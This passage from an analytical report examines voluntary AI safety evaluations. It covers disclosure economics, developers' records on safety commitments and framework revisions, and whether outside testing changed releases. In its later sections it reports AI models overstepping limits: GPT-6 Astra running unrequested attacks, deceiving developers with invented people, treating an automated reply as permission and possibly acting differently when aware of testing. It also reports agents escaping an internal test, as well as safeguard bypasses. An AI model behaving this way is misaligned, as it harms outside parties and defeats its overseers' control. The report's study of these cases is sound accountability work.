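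Official secrecy also makes silence harder to interpret. Smith points out that Dye's result also holds if the manager has information but can't credibly convey it. After White House officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments, a missing assessment no longer suggested that the developer had something to hide. The August 2026 framework keeps p low too, because reportedly neither side has to say whether a review took place.

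### Evidence from restaurant kitchens

Los Angeles County came close to running an experiment on these ideas. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had voted for hygiene grade cards. From 16 January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card after its next inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants had to display the card only if their city had adopted the county's rule. Elsewhere inspectors issued the same cards, but owners could choose whether to display them.

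Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared the two groups using every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and quarterly tax records of restaurants' revenue. The sample covered 13,544 restaurants. Inspection scores rose by 4.40 points (5.3%) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points (3.9%) where it was voluntary.

Jin and Leslie warn against concluding from the scores that voluntary disclosure works almost as well as compulsory disclosure. Most cities made disclosure compulsory within the year, so restaurants with a choice may have cleaned up because they expected to lose it. Some of the rise in scores may also reflect more lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors probably overlooked a violation for restaurants just short of that score.

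The revenue figures are more relevant to AI evaluation. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Under voluntary display, restaurants with an A gained only 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the effect of a B or a C from that of an A. Customers apparently did not punish restaurants for hiding their cards.

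Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood the rules. News coverage had stressed that restaurants had to display their grades and seldom mentioned the cities where display was voluntary, so diners assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. This is Dye's mechanism. Customers did not know that the inspectors had produced a result, so they could not tell restaurants with poor grades from restaurants with none.

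The study's most famous finding has held up less well. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and voluntary ones by 13%, compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined this using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so the following period would look healthier even if the cards had no effect. The same method also found an apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically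 significant compared with the rest of Southern California.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that the cards made people healthier. The revenue results come from separate tax data and are the better evidence that customers respond to visible grades. But Los Angeles had advantages that AI evaluation lacks. County inspectors visited every restaurant, used one scale and handed out a card that anyone could read from the pavement. Buyers of AI models have to compare results from evaluators who use different tests and have different amounts of time.

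Companies also issue unfavourable forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may fear lawsuits over late disclosure or want a reputation for candour. OpenAI may have been publishing bad news when it rated Astra's cyber capability as Critical in its own system card, although a high capability score can also help to sell a model.

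### Keeping a promise for the sake of reputation

Concern for their reputation could also make developers keep promises that no court would enforce. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how markets can get sellers to keep their promises. According to the summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), buyers in this model pay prices above the cost of production, and sellers keep quality high to avoid losing future profits.

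A simple inequality captures the trade-off for a developer that has promised, for example, to give evaluators a month with each new model. Let g be the one-off gain from breaking the promise, such as the profit from launching early. Let d be the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and r the amount the developer then loses in every later period as customers or partners leave. Let δ be the weight that the developer gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that a company with δ = 0.9 treats a dollar next period as worth 90 cents now. A loss of r in every later period is worth r(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals r·δ/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if

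g ≤ d·r·δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 10, r = 4 and δ = 0.9. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the expected loss is 18 and the developer keeps its promise. If they detect only one in five, the expected loss is 7.2 and the developer gains by breaking it. The threshold is a detection rate of about 28%. The developer's patience also matters: if outsiders detect half of all breaches but δ is 0.7, the expected loss is only 4.7 and the developer again gains by breaking its promise.

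Detection requires outsiders to know both what the developer promised and what it did. Outsiders cannot catch a company breaking a testing agreement whose terms are secret, so for most breaches of the US centre's agreements, d depends on whether one of the parties talks. d is much higher for a public promise with a fixed date, such as the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

The loss r depends on whether customers care about the breach and have a better supplier to switch to. A bank that learns its supplier cut an evaluation short may stay anyway if the supplier has the best model or if every rival does the same. The government can increase r when it is a major customer. The weight δ that a company gives to later losses is small if the company is short of cash or believes that the next few months will decide who leads the industry, however loyal its customers are now.

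The gain g from breaking a promise varies most from one occasion to the next. A developer that has promised testers a month gains more by cutting that time short when a rival is about to launch. One that has promised to hold back a dangerous model gains most by releasing it when the model would sell best. If the expected loss from breaking its word is 18, a developer keeps its word every time the gain is 10 and breaks it the first time the gain is 20. Its record up to that point would be perfect, so a kept promise is better evidence of reliability when the developer had more to gain by breaking it.

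## Have developers kept their promises about evaluation?

Developers have kept some promises in full and others late, and have rewritten a few of the most demanding. The longest record is for the commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, joined by eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored these 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

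### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises such as "protecting children". Meta scored 1 on that indicator for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

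| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, internal and external | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

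The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. The bottom score is for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The study gives it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, entirely because Palantir has a zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either figure is the lowest of the eight scores.

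The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group had two more months to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap. They think the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required. If so, part of the score reflects what these companies would have done anyway, and the study cannot separate that part from the effect of the promise.

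Eight of the 16 companies showed that they had used external red-teamers. Microsoft and Amazon showed only internal testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to show tests in all the risk areas that the commitment lists. They were also the only ones to show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their 2024 agreements with the US centre.

A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate proof that it kept a commitment, which doesn't show that it broke the commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that chose not to discuss it, perhaps for good reasons, would score zero on security. The scores also cover nothing after 2024. They are best read as a measure of how much a diligent outsider could confirm, and by that measure a company with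 a low score has at least failed to make itself accountable.

Companies judge their own records more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information because it publishes material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Both disputes are about what the commitments meant, and the White House had appointed nobody to settle them.

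### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise.

Ten of the 16 appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list of published frameworks that seems to date from the months after the summit. The other six were IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the six is among the 12 developers with published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).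 Nvidia, a late signatory, had joined the list by then, so developers could still publish a framework after missing the deadline.

One of the ten was only a draft. xAI released it in February 2025 and promised to finish it by 10 May, but also missed that deadline (Çelebi, 2025). In July, the company released Grok 4 without a public safety report (Fortune, 2025). It published a full framework dated 20 August, six months after the summit (xAI, 2025). The version of 30 December states that it complies with California's new transparency law.

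The Seoul promise commits developers to publishing a framework, setting risk thresholds and stopping when safeguards cannot keep a model below them. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of the three. Such a tally is lenient because it counts any relevant passage, whether or not the passage would stop development or deployment. For example, METR credited xAI's framework of August 2025 with conditions for halting deployment, but in 2026 a panel of experts assessing the company for a different scorecard found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to decisions about deployment.

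### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing anything about its safety tests. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual safety document, when the model was ready for full production. But days before her statement, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

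TIME reported that the first model card came out 22 days after the release and contained only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added the results of specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made significant progress in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned "third-party external testers" in the new version but did not name them.

Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The signatories include MPs, but many sit in the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their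 work.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research and two security firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 only after the public release.

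Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. Even the campaigners' briefing, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses the company of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess models before deployment. That caution is justified, because Google says it tested the model beforehand, and the Seoul text sets no date for a safety report and leaves the use of external evaluations to the company's judgement. Giving UK AISI the model late therefore did not breach the text, although it defeated much of the purpose of having a government tester.

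The briefing's other charge is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing its models, "if at all", but it didn't answer when reporters asked in April. A one-line answer would have kept the promise. Google gave that answer in August, when parliamentarians and a magazine were both asking. The pressure therefore produced some accountability, but five months after it would have been most useful and too late to affect the release.

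Other developers have also avoided publishing a safety report by disputing whether a release was covered. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". This was a fair reading of the frontier threshold in the White House commitments, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI had a weaker justification with its research tool, Deep Research, whose report came 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's card. If companies decide for themselves which releases count, they can skip a report without admitting that they have broken a commitment.

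### Grading developers as a whole

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of two regular scorecards that cover more than one set of promises. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about the making, capabilities, risks and use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Developers tended to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but did worse on explaining their methods, involving third parties and letting others reproduce the results. Readers of a typical safety report could therefore see evaluation results but have little means of checking them.

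The other scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey that included six questions on outside testing before release, and five companies responded. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

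Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. External testing is graded only as part of risk assessment, along with internal tests and rewards for finding flaws. In that area, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F.

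A developer could reasonably object to several features of this index. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so a company can't work out which failing lowered its grade. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025, which is a matter of political opinion. Another gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. These objections are weaker against the index's specific findings, such as the finding that Z.ai has published no safety framework, which the company could refute by pointing to one.

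The transparency index has a different weakness. It rewards disclosure, so a developer that openly describes poor testing could outscore a rival that tests well and says little. Neither scorecard measures broken promises, since a company can score badly on things it never promised to do.

### Rewriting a promise

A company that ignores its safety framework breaks a promise, but it can still comply with its current framework if it amends the text before doing what the old version prohibited. The amendment is usually public, which is more honest than a quiet breach. However, it also removes the standard outsiders would have used to judge the company.

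Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is on the market, one company's restraint does little to protect the public. This is plausible for a capability that any criminal can already buy elsewhere, but weaker where a second supplier would make the capability cheaper or easier to use, or where each new model can fail in its own way.

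Anthropic's change was larger. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) said the revision reinforced what had worked and added measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index credited the framework with commitments to third-party audits but urged the company to restore the pledge.

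Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, its announcement said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Its argument is serious because a company that stops competing also loses its influence over how others build and test their models.

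But when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, it was just as obvious that rivals might not stop. The pledge was valuable to outsiders because it appeared to hold even if rivals continued. If every developer may relax its standards when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, which is close to the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

People close to the company disagree about how firm the pledge had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the update, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the post on the forum LessWrong recalled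 more than a dozen occasions when employees had told him that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and they had offered the policy as an explicit commitment he could hold the company to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient" and would now rely on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. If his account is accurate, Anthropic had a reputation for having made a firm promise, while its written policy left it as much freedom as a weak promise would.

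Both companies also made the Seoul commitments, which neither can amend alone and which have no exception for what rivals do. A developer that went ahead with a model above its own threshold for intolerable risk because a competitor already had would be following its framework but breaking the Seoul commitments. It could avoid the conflict by raising the threshold first, since the Seoul text lets each company set its own.

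These two companies are not unusual. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These four are half of the eight developers that METR had credited with setting conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Around the same time, no company offered to pause first, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one, on the condition that leading companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

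### Which promises developers keep

All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but only five reported the safety evaluations they had run. Both are easy to write up once the tests are done, but a list of capabilities helps to sell the product. All 16 also counted as having joined a forum for sharing information, because membership of the US centre's research consortium was enough, but only seven showed that their forum dealt with risks.

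Self-interest explains only some of the scores. Companies have good reason to protect their model weights, which a thief could use to copy years of expensive work, yet weight security had the lowest score of all. They probably do much of this work without talking about it. The low score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is harder to excuse. Such schemes are cheap for a large company, useful to it, and pointless unless publicised, yet eight of the 16 companies showed no sign of one for their AI systems. Some of those eight build few models of their own, so the promise may never have suited them well.

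Visibility seems to affect how a company abandons a promise more than whether it does. The public could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, and Google produced one within weeks. Anthropic's pledge to pause was at least as visible, but the company publicly announced that it was dropping the pledge and gave its reasons. The main difference between the two promises was the burden of keeping them. A model card takes some staff time, whereas a developer that pauses could lose its place in the industry.

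This record is biased because journalists and campaigners can only catch developers breaking promises that outsiders can check. It therefore provides little evidence about whether developers have kept to the US centre's secret testing agreements.

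## Do voluntary evaluations change what developers build and release?

Voluntary evaluations have led developers to fix flaws in their products, but there is little evidence that the evaluations have changed a decision to release a model. If evaluations worked only through reputation, developers would respond only to results that customers or journalists could see. One way to test this is to look for changes that developers made while the results were still private.

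### Flaws that developers fixed

In July 2025, the US centre's specialists found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer session the agent was working in and impersonate the user on other websites. The centre built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, without any involvement from customers or journalists, and published its account in September.

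UK AISI spent longer testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to enforce its policies differently or retrain its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the protections substantially stronger by the end.

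Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. The company says that both governments' testers found ways around the classifiers protecting its Claude models, some before release and some after. It patched several of these weaknesses individually, but for another it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have left the model open to other attacks of the same type. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of these repairs took.

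Both companies chose which episodes to describe, and they probably left out any flaws they had decided not to fix. The governments' testers endorsed the accounts, and NIST refers to "concrete security improvements made as a result of" the US centre's work, although the centre also benefits from appearing useful. Still, the posts specify what the testers found and what the companies changed, so they are good evidence that private evaluations can improve a product.

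It is harder to tell how much outside testers contributed to the general improvement in safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the newer model's safeguards against certain kinds of malicious request. Developers were also working on safeguards during this period. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

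These repairs were also in the companies' own interest. OpenAI would lose customers over a flaw that lets an attacker impersonate ChatGPT users, and it fixed the flaw in a day. Holding back a finished model costs far more, so a developer's readiness to fix bugs is weak evidence that it would delay a launch because of an outsider's findings.

### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, the US centre and UK AISI carried out the two governments' first public tests of this kind, jointly examining an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release but published the results only afterwards. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October, and the full report, US AISI (2024), is dated 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and UK AISI announced the joint results on 18 December.

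The Sonnet report covers hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the tests took place, but presents them as part of the company's work with external experts, not as a condition of release. OpenAI set its own condition for releasing o1. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2024), the company could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI assigned that rating itself, though the governments' results could have influenced it.

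These tests established that two governments could examine an unreleased model together and publish what they found. They did not visibly change either release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network.

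Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, mainly for defending their own systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The limited release was Anthropic's own plan for getting the model to defenders before attackers had anything similar, not a response to UK AISI's findings.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, slightly better than Mythos Preview, and also completed The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI still put it on general sale that same month. The two companies made opposite decisions with similar results from the same evaluator, so the results alone can't explain either decision. The models may have differed in ways these tests did not measure, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to block misuse.

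Anthropic then developed a version for the public, Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June with strong safeguards. It kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour.

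Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a test in which researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and also a competitor, got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary and other officials about the results, and that it was unclear whether the government had asked for the test.

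The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic also disputed the finding's importance, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

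The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

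An outside test therefore led to a model being taken off the market for more than two weeks and to changes in its safeguards, but this took a legal order, after Anthropic had launched the model. The case is evidence that officials will act on an outsider's finding, which gives other developers a reason to take such findings seriously, but it doesn't show that a voluntary evaluation can stop a release by itself.

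### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and published a report on 28 September. The tests were simulated, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate is well above the 60 in 499 runs (12%) from UK AISI's exercise with apparently accidental internet access, though the two figures may not count the same thing.

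Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reassurance at the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope". Part of the evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model can behave better in everyday work and worse in a scenario modelled on earlier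 incidents. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary on 3 September would not have expected UK AISI's comparison with Sol.

OpenAI had already taken its most important precautions for its own reasons. It concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, after the model found and combined serious flaws in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had tightened its controls on training and testing after its AI agents escaped from an internal test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Once it suspected that Astra might be Critical, it tightened those controls again and paused work that did not comply. It also began monitoring Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model used tools for customers.

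UK AISI's early results may have influenced that monitoring, since they concern the behaviour it is meant to catch, but OpenAI attributes the monitoring to its experience of using Astra internally. UK AISI's final report had no visible effect on the release. The system card lists revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September, and none mentions UK AISI's findings. The last revision came a day after the final report and added an appendix about a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

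On the day UK AISI published, news broke that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gives a slightly different reason: existing protections might not be enough for future models. The reported cause is OpenAI's own tests rather than UK AISI's evaluation, although in either account the model's fault resembles the one UK AISI had found in its predecessor.

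This is the strongest evidence that a developer will give up a planned launch for safety reasons, and it came from inside the company. OpenAI's own testers can work on a model throughout its development, and they report to the people who set the launch date. An outside evaluator who found the same fault would have had only a few days to persuade those people and could not have overruled them. OpenAI was also free to decide when to try again, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

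UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra in early December, about two weeks after the model's release. The model had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. A setup error had given the model more initial access than intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test. OpenAI left the model on sale and responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

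### Days or months to test

An evaluation can't affect a launch if the results arrive too late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation is reasonable for standard tests, because a computer can run the same thousand questions on each new model overnight. It helps less when evaluators are searching for problems nobody has seen before. The US centre's specialists at first thought the two flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. They found a way to combine them into a working attack only after further analysis.

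Evaluators still had little time in 2026. SecureBio had four days with Astra and Apollo had three, far fewer than the 20 in the AEF-1 standard. Fable 5's safeguards received far more attention, but Anthropic's "thousands of hours" is a total for several organisations and its own staff, so it is unclear how long any one of them had. UK AISI was able to spend months working on OpenAI's biological safeguards because the two had not tied the project to a single launch.

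The developer also needs time after the tests to fix any flaws. OpenAI could fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day, but a redesign like the one Anthropic made to its safeguards presumably takes much longer. If testing ends the day before a launch, the developer has to delay the model or release it with a known flaw. A developer that wanted time to act on the results would schedule the tests earlier. But testing periods may also be short because development moves fast and the model isn't ready any sooner.

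### Who deserves the credit?

Nobody can observe the release that would have happened without an evaluation. Suppose a developer's staff find a fault on Monday, UK AISI reports the same fault on Wednesday, and the developer fixes it on Friday. The developer can truthfully say it acted after hearing from UK AISI, but it might have fixed the fault anyway. Or it might have ignored its own staff until an outsider agreed with them, in which case UK AISI's report was decisive even though it contained nothing new.

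The effect of an evaluation may also be hard to see. A developer that expects a difficult test may fix its model before handing it over. The evaluator then finds few problems and the launch goes ahead on schedule, so the test seems pointless even though it worked.

Better records would help show whether evaluations change what developers release. Before testing starts, a developer could give the evaluator a sealed note of its planned launch date, customers and safeguards. Comparing the note with the actual release would show what had changed, although not always why. None of the public pledges includes this step.

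In the table below, "documented" means that a participant has described a specific finding and a change that followed from it. "Plausible" means that outside tests or concerns came before a relevant decision and could have influenced it. "None shown" means that the public evidence suggests another cause or no change. GPT-5.6 is rated "plausible" because officials limited its launch, but the public does not know whether they relied on test results.

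| Case | What the developer did | Effect of outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fixed two flaws within one business day | Documented |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Changed engineering, enforcement and classifiers | Documented |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Patched weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards | Documented |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Released both models | None shown |
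| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited the model to trusted organisations | None shown |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Suspended the model and added a classifier | Documented, but through a legal order |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Limited the first release to approved partners | Plausible |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Released the model with added monitoring | Plausible for the monitoring; none shown for the release |
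| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Shelved the planned release | None shown; internal tests were the reported cause |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had | None shown |

All the documented effects of ordinary voluntary testing are fixes to products or safeguards. This may partly reflect what companies are willing to publish. A developer gains from announcing that it fixed a flaw with the government's help, but may not want to reveal that officials persuaded it not to launch a product. The table could therefore understate how much private evaluations influence releases.

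### What governments learn

Governments can use the results of a voluntary evaluation even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI, as well as to help developers secure their systems.

The Zero Energy results are an example. The institute built the test in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that advises British organisations on computer security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that when the results came out, the NCSC urged organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they did not need to be online, and to deal with known weaknesses within hours instead of days. The NCSC also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. A hospital or a bank can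 follow this advice whatever OpenAI does with its model.

Ministers also saw the findings before the public did. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the institute had already shared them with the prime minister when he said, the day before publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. In the United States, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached officials privately and led to an order within days. The US centre can still brief officials privately, even though it has stopped publishing its assessments.

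Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulation did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, but thought the tests had changed how urgently organisations needed to follow it.

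## Can an evaluator be independent when the developer controls access?

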